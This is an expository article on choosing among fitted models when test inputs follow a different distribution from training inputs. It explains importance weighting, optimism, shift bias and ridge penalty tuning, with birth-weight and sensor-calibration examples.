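# Selecting a Model When Test Inputs Differ from Training Inputs: Why Training Error Misleads and How Shift-Aware Criteria Differ

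## Covariate shift and what it means to select a model

Covariate shift occurs when the inputs on which a predictive model is used follow a different distribution from its training inputs, while the relation between input and output stays the same. It causes trouble for model selection, which means choosing one fitted model from several, because the usual methods evaluate every model on inputs like those in the training data.

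In *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) predict a baby's weight from US birth certificate data, such as the mother's age and body mass index, the cigarettes she smoked and the length of the pregnancy. They fit the predictor to records from 2016 and use it on records from 2024. The population of mothers changed between those years. The share of women who smoked during pregnancy fell from 7.2% to 2.4%, according to *Births* (Osterman, Hamilton and colleagues, June 2026), the National Center for Health Statistics' official tabulation of 2024 births. Births to Hispanic mothers rose from 23.5% to 27.4% of the total (Grünebaum and Chervenak, 2026, *Trends in US Live Births by Race and Ethnicity, 2016-2024*). *Changes in birth certificate-reported prevalence of congenital anomalies at live birth* (Chen, Liang and Wang, 2026) reports that participation in the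 federal food programme for pregnant women dropped from 39.0% to 29.8% between 2016 and 2022, while obesity, diabetes and hypertension became more common.

Some of these changes directly affect the prediction. Smoking during pregnancy is associated with low birth weight (Drake, Driscoll and Mathews, 2018, *Cigarette Smoking During Pregnancy*), so a predictor fitted to 2016 births gives more weight to smokers' babies than a predictor for 2024 should. A cheap air-quality sensor calibrated in summer and left running into winter has the same problem, since most of the temperatures it is then exposed to were rare or absent during calibration.

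### Source, target and the kind of change

The input $x$ is everything the model uses to predict the output $y$. The labelled training data come from the source distribution, here the births of 2016. People will use or test the model on data from the target distribution, here the births of 2024. The densities $p_S(x)$ and $p_T(x)$ describe how common an input $x$ is in the source and target distributions, respectively.

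A loss $\ell(y, f(x))$ is a number that measures how badly the prediction $f(x)$ misses the actual output $y$. For birth weight the natural choice is the squared difference; for a classifier it is often 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The source risk of a fitted model $f$ is its expected loss on new data from the source distribution, and its target risk is its expected loss on new data from the target distribution:

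$$R_S(f) = \mathbb{E}_S[\ell(y, f(x))], \qquad R_T(f) = \mathbb{E}_T[\ell(y, f(x))].$$

Both expressions use the same model and loss, but their values can differ because each input occurs with a different frequency. Hou and Xia (2026), in *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift*, note that a function can be close to the truth on average under the source distribution but far from it under the target when regions that matter in the target have little probability in the source.

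Covariate shift occurs when $p_S(x) \neq p_T(x)$ but the distribution of the output given the input, $p(y \mid x)$, is the same in both. "Covariate" is the statistician's word for an input variable. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, credit the term to a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira.

Two other kinds of change are easy to confuse with covariate shift. One is a change in the output given the input, often called concept shift. For example, an ageing sensor may read 40 for air that used to read 30, so the same reading $x$ comes to mean a different $y$. The other is label shift, in which the classes become more or less common but the inputs within each class look as they did before, as when a disease spreads and its symptoms stay the same.

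Real data often mix these. *Low-Cost Sensor Calibration for Indoor Air Quality Monitoring* (2026) tested calibration models across locations, periods and events, and found that a fixed calibration degraded by 24.6% to 57.2% in one scenario. The paper attributes this to long-term drift in deployment, which calls for recalibration with new reference measurements. To the extent that the sensor itself has changed, reweighting the old data will not correct the calibration.

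Whether a change counts as covariate shift also depends on which inputs the model uses. The share of babies born before 37 weeks rose between 2016 and 2024 in every racial and ethnic group that Osterman and colleagues tabulate, for example from 13.77% to 14.86% among Black mothers and from 9.04% to 9.49% among White mothers. For a model that predicts preterm birth from the mother's race alone, the distribution of the output given the input has therefore changed, so the covariate shift assumption is false. In the birth-weight model of Zhang and colleagues, the length of the pregnancy is an input, so the same rise is part of the shift in inputs. Covariate shift then requires only that babies with the same certificate entries have the same distribution of weights in both years. Chen and colleagues report that the median birth weight fell from 3,310 grams in 2016 to 3,285 grams in 2022, but this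 doesn't refute the assumption, because a different mix of mothers can produce a different mix of weights even if nothing else changes.

### What an analyst selects, and by which score

Most learning methods have settings that the analyst must choose. Ridge regression has a penalty $\lambda$, which controls how strongly the fit shrinks coefficients towards zero, and polynomial regression has a degree. A kernel method has a width, roughly the distance over which it treats two inputs as similar, and a neural network has a number of training steps. Each choice of settings gives a different fitted model, called a candidate. Selecting a model means computing a score for each candidate and keeping the one with the lowest score.

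The quantity that matters is target risk, and nobody can observe it. Every practical method minimises a stand-in.

The simplest stand-in is training error, the average loss on the data used to fit the model. It is available as soon as the model is fitted. But a flexible enough candidate can reach zero training error without learning anything useful. For example, a polynomial of degree nine can pass exactly through any ten points with distinct inputs.

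Source validation error is the average loss on held-out data from the source distribution. It is usually computed by ordinary cross-validation, which splits the training set into $k$ parts, fits the model on all but one, measures the loss on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. When the source and target distributions are the same, leave-one-out cross-validation is almost unbiased, because its expected value is exactly the risk of a model fitted to one fewer observation. Sugiyama and colleagues show that this property fails under covariate shift. The held-out points still come from the source distribution, so the procedure estimates source risk no matter how many of them there are.

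Practitioners in sensor calibration have made a similar complaint. *Low-Cost Outdoor Air Quality Monitoring and Sensor Calibration* (2019), a survey, holds that random test subsets and cross-validation do not suit air-quality data, partly because measurements close in time resemble one another. That is a separate problem from covariate shift, but the survey recommends evaluation data that span a long period and varied pollutant levels and weather, which amounts to asking for a test set similar to the conditions of use.

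The remaining scores estimate target risk directly. With enough labelled target data, an analyst could average the loss on it. Without labels, analysts usually reweight the source losses, and the rest of this section explains why that can work.

### The importance-weighting identity

The importance weight of an input is its target density divided by its source density:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}.$$

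The weight is above 1 for inputs that are more common in the target than in the source, and below 1 for inputs that are rarer. If smoking were the only input in the birth data, a mother who smoked would get a weight of 2.4/7.2, or one third, and a mother who did not would get 97.6/92.8, or about 1.05. Smokers can also be more common in the target. Drake and colleagues found that 25.1% of mothers in West Virginia smoked during pregnancy in 2016, so if an analyst fits a model to the whole country and uses it there, each smoker in the training data has a weight of about 3.5.

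The reason to care about this ratio is that it turns an average over the source into an average over the target. Take any fixed model $f$ and write out its target risk:

$$
\begin{aligned}
R_T(f) &= \int\!\!\int \ell(y, f(x))\, p(y \mid x)\, p_T(x)\, dy\, dx \\
&= \int\!\!\int \frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\, \ell(y, f(x))\, p(y \mid x)\, p_S(x)\, dy\, dx \\
&= \mathbb{E}_S[\, w(x)\, \ell(y, f(x))\,].
\end{aligned}
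$$

The first line is the definition of target risk, and the second multiplies and divides by $p_S(x)$. The integrand is then the weighted loss times the source density of $(x, y)$, so target risk equals the source average of $w(x)$ times the loss.

A small calculation, using the real smoking rates and invented losses in squared kilograms, shows how this affects the choice between two candidate models. Candidate A does better on smokers' babies, and candidate B does slightly better on all other babies.

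| Candidate | Loss, smokers | Loss, non-smokers | Source risk (7.2% smokers) | Target risk (2.4% smokers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.300 | 0.252 | 0.2555 | 0.2532 |
| B | 0.400 | 0.247 | 0.2580 | 0.2507 |

A has the lower source risk and B has the lower target risk. An analyst who knew the source risk exactly from unlimited 2016 data would still pick the wrong candidate for 2024. Weighting the 2016 losses by one third and 1.05 reproduces the last column exactly and ranks the candidates correctly. The gap is tiny here because only one input changed and few mothers smoked in either year. With many inputs, the weight is a ratio of joint densities, which the changes in each input alone do not determine, since mothers who smoke also differ in age, education and many other ways.

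With a continuous input the weights can vary far more. Sugiyama and colleagues use a toy problem in which source inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and target inputs follow one with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.25. About 98% of target inputs lie above 1.5, compared with 16% of source inputs. The weight is about 0.0007 at $x = 1$, where the source density is highest, 0.45 at $x = 1.5$ and nearly 15 at $x = 2$. Most training points therefore have almost no effect on the estimate, which depends mainly on the few with the largest inputs. The identity still holds exactly for averages over infinitely many points, but an estimate from 150 points, the sample size they use, can differ considerably from that average.

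The identity needs two conditions, and the derivation shows where each one enters.

The first line uses a single $p(y \mid x)$ for both distributions, so the distribution of the output given the input must be the same in both. If it has changed, the weighted average estimates the risk the model would have on the target inputs under the old relation. Analysts cannot detect this error from unlabelled target inputs. They can sometimes make the assumption about a transformed input instead of the raw one. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) makes it about a learned representation, a compressed version of the input meant to keep what matters for the output.

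The second line divides by $p_S(x)$, so it requires overlap, meaning that every input that can occur in the target can also occur in the source. If the technician calibrated the sensor only on days above 15 °C, there are no losses from freezing days to weight up. The weighted average then covers only the part of the target that the source reaches. Because losses are never negative, this average is at most the full target average, which can make the model look better than it is. The theoretical results of Zhang and colleagues require a stronger condition than overlap, that the weights stay below some finite bound. The toy problem meets this condition, with a largest weight of about 29.

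The identity also holds only for an $f$ that does not depend on the data being averaged. If the same observations are used to fit the model and to score it, weighting them does not remove the optimistic bias in the score. Importance-weighted cross-validation, the best-known weighted score, therefore applies the weights to held-out losses.

The weights can also be used in fitting, which adds another tuning parameter. An analyst can estimate the coefficients by minimising a weighted loss, with each weight raised to a power $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, called the weight exponent. At $\gamma = 0$ the fit is ordinary least squares, with no correction for the shift, and at $\gamma = 1$ the correction is full. Zhang and colleagues use eleven candidates, with exponents $0, 0.1, \dots, 1$, and Sugiyama and colleagues use the same grid in their toy problem. The exponent determines how each candidate is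 fitted, but a score that estimates target risk still needs the full weight $w(x)$ for every candidate, whatever its exponent.

### Which data the analyst has

Most of the literature on this problem assumes a labelled sample from the source, a sample of inputs from the target, and no target labels. The target inputs are needed because the weights are usually unknown and must be estimated by comparing the two sets of inputs. They tend to be easy to get, since inputs are often available before outputs. For example, a clinic knows a mother's age and smoking history months before the baby's birth weight is known. In the births study, each trial used 50 to 200 labelled records from 2016 and 1,000 records from 2024 with the birth weights left out.

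The training and test samples can come from the same table. *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation* (2026) treats filling in missing values as regression under covariate shift, where a model learns from the rows that have a value and predicts it in the rows that don't.

Without target labels, it is hard to select a model and hard to check a selection method in practice. Researchers who compare selection methods therefore withhold target labels from the methods until evaluation. Zhang and colleagues set aside a further 1,000 records from 2024 with their birth weights, and used them only to measure how well each method had done.

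## Why the lowest training error can pick a model worse than a simple baseline

An analyst who ranks candidates by training error makes two mistakes at once. The outputs in the score are the ones the fit has already adapted to, and the inputs come from the source distribution although the target is what matters. The two mistakes need different remedies, so it helps to separate them. For a fitted model $\hat f$ with training error $\mathrm{TE}(\hat f)$,

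$$R_T(\hat f) - \mathrm{TE}(\hat f) = \underbrace{R_S(\hat f) - \mathrm{TE}(\hat f)}_{\text{optimism}} + \underbrace{R_T(\hat f) - R_S(\hat f)}_{\text{shift bias}}.$$

Optimism is how much training error underestimates source risk because the model was fit to the same data. Statisticians usually average it over possible training sets, since training error can exceed source risk by chance in any one sample. Shift bias is target risk minus source risk, and it can be positive or negative.

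More training data reduces optimism, and cross-validation corrects for it. Neither addresses shift bias, because both use only source data. Refitting on more data changes the model and therefore its shift bias, but in general the bias goes to zero only if the model family contains the true relation.

### Optimism and what cross-validation corrects

Take outputs $y_i = f(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\hat y_i$ be the model's fitted value at $x_i$. Now imagine a fresh output $y_i^*$ at the same input. Expanding both squares and subtracting gives

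$$\mathbb{E}(y_i^* - \hat y_i)^2 - \mathbb{E}(y_i - \hat y_i)^2 = 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(y_i, \hat y_i).$$

Everything except the cross terms cancels. These differ because the training output helped to determine the fitted value, while the fresh output is independent of it. Averaged over the $n$ training points, the optimism is $2\sigma^2 \mathrm{df}/n$, where $\mathrm{df}$ is the sum of the covariances between each training output and its fitted value, divided by $\sigma^2$. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, attribute this result to Bradley Efron and call $\mathrm{df}$ the effective degrees of freedom. For least squares with $p$ linearly independent input columns, $\mathrm{df}$ is $p$, so doubling the data halves the optimism.

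The formula applies to new outputs at the training inputs. Patil and colleagues also consider the more realistic case of new inputs from the same distribution. For least squares with normally distributed inputs and a correctly specified model, the optimism is then $\sigma^2\left(p/n + p/(n-p-1)\right)$. With 2 coefficients and 110 observations, the two formulas give $0.0364\sigma^2$ and $0.0369\sigma^2$. With 50 coefficients and 100 observations, they give $\sigma^2$ and $1.52\sigma^2$, so optimism is no longer a small correction to training error.

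The problem is worse for very flexible models. Any model that passes through every training point has $n$ effective degrees of freedom, however well or badly it predicts between them. If all the candidates are large neural networks that fit the training data perfectly, training error cannot rank them.

For smooth models with a fixed number of parameters, there is a sharp result on how much cross-validation changes. Dæhlen, Hjort and Hobæk Haff (2026), in *The asymptotic effect of tuning parameters*, consider a tuning parameter $\lambda$ that varies continuously, such as a ridge penalty, and compare training error with leave-one-out cross-validation, in which each held-out part is a single observation. They prove that

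$$\mathrm{CV}(\lambda) = \mathrm{TE}(\lambda) - \frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}(J^{-1}C) + \text{a remainder smaller than } \frac{1}{n}.$$

Here $J$ measures how strongly the fitting equations respond to a change in the parameters, and $C$ is the average product of an observation's contribution to those equations and the gradient of its loss. Leaving out one observation changes the fitted parameters, and therefore the loss at that observation, by an amount of order $1/n$. For least squares with constant noise variance, the correction is $+2\sigma^2 p/n$, the same as Efron's formula.

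Because the correction is so small, tuning $\lambda$ by either score gives coefficients with the same limiting distribution as $n$ grows. Dæhlen and colleagues call this somewhat surprising, since in most applications the two scores lead to very different choices. In small samples, the term of order $1/n$ can be large compared with the differences between candidates. Their theorem also doesn't cover a choice between a finite number of separate models.

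The exception arises when every value of the tuning parameter leads to the same fitted model in the limit. The candidates' risks then differ only by order $1/n$, the same order as the gap between training error and cross-validation, so the equivalence proof fails. On average, cross-validation gets these small differences right and training error gets them wrong. In a single sample, neither is reliable. Both scores fluctuate by order $1/\sqrt{n}$, and although much of that fluctuation is common to all candidates and cancels in comparisons, the rest is typically as large as the differences in risk.

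Their example of the exception is a classifier that mixes two ways of fitting the same probability model, when that model is correct. Varying the weight exponent can also produce this exception. Zhang and colleagues show that if the linear model is correctly specified, weighted least squares converges to the same coefficients for every exponent between 0 and 1. The choice of exponent then mainly affects the variance of the estimates, and an analyst who picks one by cross-validation is choosing between nearly equal models.

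Dæhlen and colleagues assume that all the data come from one distribution, so applying their result to covariate shift is a small inference. The labelled source sample meets their assumption whatever the target distribution is, so both scores approach source risk, and tuning by either leads to the model that is best for the source. Cross-validation is still worth doing in small samples, but *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) warns that settings tuned on the source can be overfitted or overconfident on the target. In the toy problem of Sugiyama and colleagues, ordinary cross-validation was heavily biased and led to much larger test errors than the weighted version.

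### Shift bias as a covariance

Shift bias has an exact formula. Fix a model $f$ and write $L = \ell(y, f(x))$ for its loss on an observation. The importance-weighting identity gives $R_T(f) = \mathbb{E}_S[w(x)L]$. If overlap holds, the weights average to 1 over the source, because $\mathbb{E}_S[w(x)]$ is the integral of the target density. So

$$R_T(f) - R_S(f) = \mathbb{E}_S[w(x)L] - \mathbb{E}_S[w(x)]\,\mathbb{E}_S[L] = \mathrm{Cov}_S(w(x), L).$$

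A model does worse on the target than on the source when its losses are larger on the inputs that the target favours. A large shift alone does not cause shift bias. If a sensor calibrated in summer is equally inaccurate at every temperature, its average error is the same in winter as in summer, however much the temperatures differ. The magnitude of the covariance between the weights and the losses is at most the product of their standard deviations, so it is small if either barely varies.

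For a small shift, *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) expresses the first-order change in expected loss as a covariance between the loss and the quantity whose distribution shifts. Suppose age is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_a^2$ in the source population, and the target population is older by a small amount $d$, with the same variance. The weight at age $a$ is then approximately $1 + d(a-\mu)/\sigma_a^2$. The shift bias is about $d\,\mathrm{Cov}(a, L)/\sigma_a^2$, or $d$ times the slope of a linear regression of the loss on age. If the loss rises by 0.01 per year of age, a population two years older has a risk about 0.02 higher.

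The sample size $n$ does not appear in the covariance. Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, sums up a related problem in survey statistics as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". In Meng's identity, the gap between the average of the recorded data and the population average is the product of three factors. The first is the correlation between a person's value and whether the data include that person, the second depends on the fraction of the population recorded, and the third depends on how much the values vary. In the covariance formula, the loss corresponds to the value, and the importance weight corresponds to the indicator for being recorded.

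Shift bias matters for selection only if it differs between candidates. Subtracting the formula for model B from the formula for model A gives

$$R_T(f_A) - R_T(f_B) = \big[R_S(f_A) - R_S(f_B)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}_S(w(x), L_A - L_B).$$

If both models get worse by the same amount on the target, their ranking stays the same. It flips when the covariance between the weight and the difference in losses has the opposite sign to the gap in source risk and is larger in magnitude. This happens with the two birth-weight candidates from the smoking calculation. Candidate A is better on the source by 0.0026, but the covariance is 0.0050 in B's favour, so B is better on the target by 0.0025 (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding).

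A bound on the size of the shift bias is of limited use for ranking models because the sign of the bias also matters. *TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) studies how performance on the original data changes when an updated model replaces an old one. It separates the gaps due to finite samples from a covariate-shift penalty, which is the absolute difference between a fixed model's risks under the two input distributions. It bounds this penalty by the sensitivity of the model's loss to its inputs times a distance between the two distributions. The bound can warn an analyst that a model may degrade, but it cannot distinguish a candidate that gains from the shift from one that loses by it.

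The shift harms some methods more than others. Patil and colleagues measure this on their scale of effective degrees of freedom, which they split into parts due to variance, bias and covariate shift. They ran a simulation with 200 training points, 100 inputs and a linear true relation, in which they shifted and rescaled the test inputs and tuned each method for the lowest error under the shift. Random forests had the smallest part due to the shift, while the part due to bias was smallest for ridge regression.

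### A ridge regression that loses to predicting zero

A small example shows both faults. Of 110 labelled points, 100 are of kind 1, with input $x = (\sqrt{1.1}, 0)$, and 10 are of kind 2, with input $x = (0, \sqrt{1.1})$. The output is $x \cdot \beta$ plus noise of variance 2.2, with $\beta = (1, 0.1)$. In the target the proportions are reversed, with ten inputs in eleven of kind 2, so the weight is 0.1 for kind 1 and 10 for kind 2.

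Each kind has its own coefficient, so the model estimates two separate averages, a large one from a hundred points and a small one from ten. The model family contains the true relation, which is the same in source and target.

Ridge regression chooses coefficients that minimise the average squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of their squares. Let $s_j$ be the average of the squared $j$th input over the training points, which gives $s = (1, 0.1)$. The least-squares estimate of $\beta_j$ has mean $\beta_j$ and variance $2.2/(110\,s_j) = 0.02/s_j$, and ridge regression multiplies it by $s_j/(s_j+\lambda)$. Its squared bias is therefore $\lambda^2\beta_j^2/(s_j+\lambda)^2$ and its variance is $0.02\,s_j/(s_j+\lambda)^2$. Adding these and weighting by how much each coefficient matters gives the excess error, the expected squared error beyond the unavoidable noise of 2.2:

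$$\sum_{j=1}^{2} m_j\,\frac{\lambda^2\beta_j^2 + 0.02\,s_j}{(s_j + \lambda)^2}.$$

The vector $m$ equals $s = (1, 0.1)$ for source risk and $t = (0.1, 1)$ for target risk, where $t$ contains the average squared inputs under the target.

| Candidate | Expected training error | Source excess error | Target excess error | Shift bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0$ (least squares) | 2.160 | 0.040 | 0.202 | +0.162 |
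| $\lambda = 0.03$ | 2.162 | 0.032 | 0.121 | +0.089 |
| $\lambda = 0.1$ | 2.174 | 0.030 | 0.055 | +0.025 |
| $\lambda = 0.3$ | 2.226 | 0.067 | 0.025 | −0.042 |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 2.432 | 0.256 | 0.035 | −0.221 |
| Always predict zero | 3.201 | 1.001 | 0.110 | −0.891 |

Selecting by training error gives $\lambda = 0$ for every training set, because $\lambda = 0$ is least squares, which by definition minimizes training error. The least-squares fit has an excess error of 0.202 on the target, nearly twice that of always predicting zero.

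The second coefficient causes the damage. Its least-squares estimate is based on only ten points and has variance 0.2, whereas guessing zero gives a squared error of only 0.01, because the true value is 0.1. This difference has little effect on source error because kind 2 is rare there, but almost every target input is of kind 2.

Anyone looking only at source data would also reject the better of these two rules, because predicting zero has an excess error of 1.001 there. That rule does badly on kind 1, which almost never appears in the target.

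Part of the failure is due to optimism, the amount by which training error underestimates source risk on average. At $\lambda = 0$ the source risk is $2.2 + 0.040 = 2.240$ and the expected training error is 2.160. The gap of 0.080 matches Efron's formula for two coefficients, $2 \times 2.2 \times 2/110$. Leave-one-out cross-validation corrects this gap almost exactly, with an expected value of 2.242. An analyst with an accurate source validation error would choose $\lambda = 0.1$, which cuts the target excess error to 0.055 and beats predicting zero. The choice will vary from sample to sample, because the source risks at $\lambda = 0.03$ and $\lambda = 0.1$ differ by less than 0.002.

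The best choice for the target is $\lambda = 0.3$, with an excess error of 0.025, less than half that of $\lambda = 0.1$. The covariance formula shows why source validation misses it. Moving from 0.1 to 0.3 raises source risk by 0.037, but the covariance of the weight with the change in loss is −0.067, since the stronger penalty lowers the loss on kind 2 and raises it on kind 1. Target risk therefore changes by the sum, −0.030. *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) makes the general point that the best penalty for the source may be a poor one for the target, particularly when the target is concentrated in directions that the source covers weakly.

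These figures are averages over training sets, so individual results may differ. If the noise is normal, least squares does worse on the target than predicting zero in about 46% of training sets. Its average error is still higher because the gap in error is much larger in those training sets than in the others.

The result also depends on the second coefficient being small. With $\beta = (1, 1)$, least squares still has a target excess error of 0.202, but predicting zero has an error of 1.100, and $\lambda = 0.03$ is the best of the listed penalties for both source and target. One example is not enough to establish the general conditions under which source tuning does harm. With 11,000 points in the same proportions, the target excess error of least squares falls to 0.002. Sugiyama and colleagues note that unweighted fitting still converges to the right parameters under covariate shift if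 the model is correct.

### Corrections that training error can never select

No amount of source data will correct the unweighted fit of a misspecified model. *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression* (2025) notes that minimising the average loss on source samples may not give a good predictor for the target. An analyst can try to correct the fit with importance weights, but must then choose the weight exponent $\gamma$. Training error cannot guide that choice, because the unweighted fit ($\gamma = 0$) minimises it by definition.

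The unweighted least-squares fit, $\gamma = 0$, minimises the average squared error on the training data over all coefficient vectors. Every other exponent gives a coefficient vector in the same family, so its training error can't be lower. Selecting by training error therefore returns $\gamma = 0$ whatever the shift, the sample size or the true relation, unless a weighted fit ties by giving the same fitted values. Ridge regression has its lowest training error at $\lambda = 0$ for the same reason.

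Suppose the analyst fits the two-kinds data with a simpler model that predicts one constant for every input. This model is misspecified, because the average output is 1.049 for kind 1 and 0.105 for kind 2. Weighted least squares sets the constant to a weighted average of the training outputs, and the exponent $\gamma$ determines each kind's total weight. At $\gamma = 0$, the hundred points of kind 1 have ten times the total weight of the ten points of kind 2. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the two kinds have equal weight, and at $\gamma = 1$ kind 2 has ten times the weight of kind 1.

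| Weight exponent | Average constant | Source excess, 110 points | Target excess, 110 points | Source excess, unlimited data | Target excess, unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma = 0$ | 0.963 | 0.094 | 0.690 | 0.074 | 0.670 |
| $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0.577 | 0.283 | 0.283 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| $\gamma = 1$ | 0.191 | 0.852 | 0.256 | 0.670 | 0.074 |

With unlimited data, the unweighted constant has a target excess error of 0.670, about six times the 0.110 from predicting zero. Optimism is then zero and training error equals source risk, so training error and cross-validation both choose the unweighted constant, the worst of the three models for the target. More data does not reduce the shift bias of 0.596. With only 110 points, even the fully corrected constant does worse than predicting zero (0.256 versus 0.110), because it relies mainly on ten observations, which adds a variance of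 0.182.

Averaging the training losses with weights $w(x)$ removes the shift bias but not the optimism. Zhang and colleagues define the $\gamma = 1$ fit as the minimiser of this weighted average, so selecting an exponent by weighted training error always returns $\gamma = 1$, full correction, whatever the data. Unweighted training error likewise always selects no correction.

In the ridge example, the weighted training error is still lowest at $\lambda = 0$. Each kind has its own coefficient, so $\lambda = 0$ gives the smallest squared error within each kind, however the two kinds are weighted. Weighting also increases the optimism. At $\lambda = 0$ the expected weighted training error is 1.998 and the target risk is 2.402, a gap of 0.404, compared with 0.080 without weights. The gap is larger because the weights put most of the score on kind 2, where ten points determine the coefficient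 and the fit follows their noise most closely.

Scores that correct one fault, both or neither therefore lead to different penalties in the ridge example:

| Score | Corrects optimism | Corrects shift bias | Penalty with the lowest expected score | Target excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training error | no | no | 0 | 0.202 |
| Weighted training error | no | yes | 0 | 0.202 |
| Source validation error | yes | no | 0.1 | 0.055 |
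| Weighted validation error | yes | yes | 0.3 | 0.025 |

The last row assumes exact weights and enough held-out data to average out the noise. If the analyst has only the 110 points, the ten of kind 2 account for ten elevenths of the total weight.

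## When tuning on the training distribution does harm and when it does not

Tuning on source data does harm only when the candidates rank differently on source data than on target data. By the covariance formula, two models can switch order only if the difference in their losses is correlated with the importance weight.

### Errors that do not vary with the shifted inputs

*Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) calls an input a prediction error modifier if a model's expected loss changes with that input's value. If a clinical risk model predicts less accurately for older patients, age is a prediction error modifier for that model.

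Suppose that only an input $z$ shifts, while the other inputs keep the same distribution at each value of $z$. The weight then depends on $z$ alone, and

$$\mathrm{Cov}_S(w(z), L) = \mathrm{Cov}_S\big(w(z),\, \mathbb{E}_S[L \mid z]\big).$$

If $z$ is not a prediction error modifier, $\mathbb{E}_S[L \mid z]$ is constant and the covariance is zero, so target risk equals source risk. An analyst can look for modifiers without target labels by regressing held-out squared errors on the inputs. The check is least reliable in the regions that matter most, where target inputs are common but source observations are few.

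Choosing a model requires less than this. With squared error, a model's expected loss at an input is the noise variance there plus the squared distance between the prediction and the true average output. The noise variance is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when comparing them. Noise that grows with age makes every model look better on a young source population than it will be on an old target population, but it does not change how the models rank.

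A simulation by Steingrimsson and colleagues shows both effects. The true relation is the quadratic $1 + x + 0.5x^2$, the noise grows with $x$, and larger values of $x$ are more common in the target. They fitted a quadratic and a straight line, each with and without importance weights, and averaged the errors over 10,000 runs.

| Fitted model | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, unweighted | 22.5 | 45.8 |
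| Quadratic, weighted | 22.8 | 46.2 |
| Straight line, unweighted | 34.5 | 66.3 |
| Straight line, weighted | 43.6 | 58.0 |

Source error ranks the two quadratics correctly, even though the unweighted quadratic's source error is about half its target error, almost entirely because of the noise. It ranks the two straight lines in the wrong order, so an analyst who used it to choose between them would pick the unweighted line, which has a target error of 66.3 instead of 58.0. The weighted held-out losses averaged within 0.1 of the true target error for all four models.

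### What a correctly specified model guarantees

The quadratics illustrate a general result. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a linear model is correctly specified and the noise variance is constant, unweighted least squares has the lowest expected target error of all the fits in its weighted family. Every such fit is a fixed matrix times the training outputs, $\hat\theta_\gamma = L_\gamma y$, once the inputs are given. The extra target error from using exponent $\gamma$ instead of 0 is

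$$\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\big[\Sigma_T (L_\gamma - L_0)(L_\gamma - L_0)^\top\big] \ge 0,$$

where $\Sigma_T$ is the average of $h(x)h(x)^\top$ over the target and $h(x)$ is the vector of terms in the model.

The proof is essentially the Gauss–Markov argument. All the fits are unbiased, and the difference between a weighted fit and the unweighted one is uncorrelated with the unweighted fit. The weighted fit's variance is therefore the unweighted fit's variance plus the variance of the difference. The target distribution affects the size of this added term through $\Sigma_T$ but cannot make it negative. The result also covers averages of several weighted fits, and it holds for estimated weights provided they are estimated from inputs alone.

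If the noise variance changes with the input, the most efficient weights are the inverse noise variances, which need not resemble the importance weights.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extend the comparison to all methods, including those outside the weighted family. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters under which the observed outputs are most probable, and for normal noise of constant variance it is least squares. They show that in large enough samples its excess target risk is, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, at most

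$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1})}{n}.$$

Here $\mathcal{I}_S$ and $\mathcal{I}_T$ are the Fisher information matrices, which measure how precisely one observation from the source or the target determines the parameters. The paper also proves a lower bound of the same order for every method. Neither bound requires the importance weights to be bounded. An earlier result by Shimodaira covered only weighted likelihood estimators, and only in the limit of infinite data.

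For linear regression, the trace is the sum of the ratios of target to source variance over the input directions. In the two-kinds ridge example it is $0.1/1 + 1/0.1 = 10.1$. Multiplying this by the noise variance divided by the sample size, 0.02, gives 0.202, the target excess error of least squares in that example. Without a shift the trace would be 2 and the error 0.040.

Least squares is therefore optimal in the sense of Ge and colleagues in a problem where it does worse than predicting zero. This is possible because the lower bound concerns the worst case over a range of possible parameters, and predicting zero does well only when the second coefficient is small.

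The example also shows the limit of this guarantee, because tuning the ridge penalty on the source did harm even though the model was correctly specified. The results of Zhang and colleagues and of Ge and colleagues are about estimators without a penalty, so they justify fitting a correct model without importance weights but not choosing a penalty from source data.

### Each direction has its own best penalty

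The formula for the excess error of ridge regression shows why the penalty is different. It applies when the inputs are orthogonal, meaning that the average product of any two different inputs over the training data is zero. With $s_j$ and $m_j$ again the average squared inputs in the training data and in the distribution on which the model is judged, differentiating the excess error with respect to $\lambda$ gives

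$$\sum_j \frac{2\,m_j s_j}{(s_j+\lambda)^3}\left(\lambda\beta_j^2 - \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right).$$

Each term is zero at

$$\lambda_j = \frac{\sigma^2}{n\,\beta_j^2}.$$

This is the best penalty for direction $j$ alone. It depends on the noise, the sample size and the strength of the signal in that direction, but not on how common the direction is in either distribution. It is high where the signal is weak, because the estimate there is mostly noise.

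Ridge regression has a single penalty for all directions, so it must compromise. Setting the whole sum to zero gives

$$\frac{1}{\lambda^*} = \frac{\sum_j a_j/\lambda_j}{\sum_j a_j}, \qquad a_j = \frac{m_j s_j}{(s_j+\lambda^*)^3}.$$

The best overall penalty is a weighted harmonic mean of the best penalties for the individual directions. The target affects it only through $m_j$, which determines how much weight each direction gets. The best penalty rises when a shift puts more of the target in weak-signal directions and falls when it puts more in strong-signal directions.

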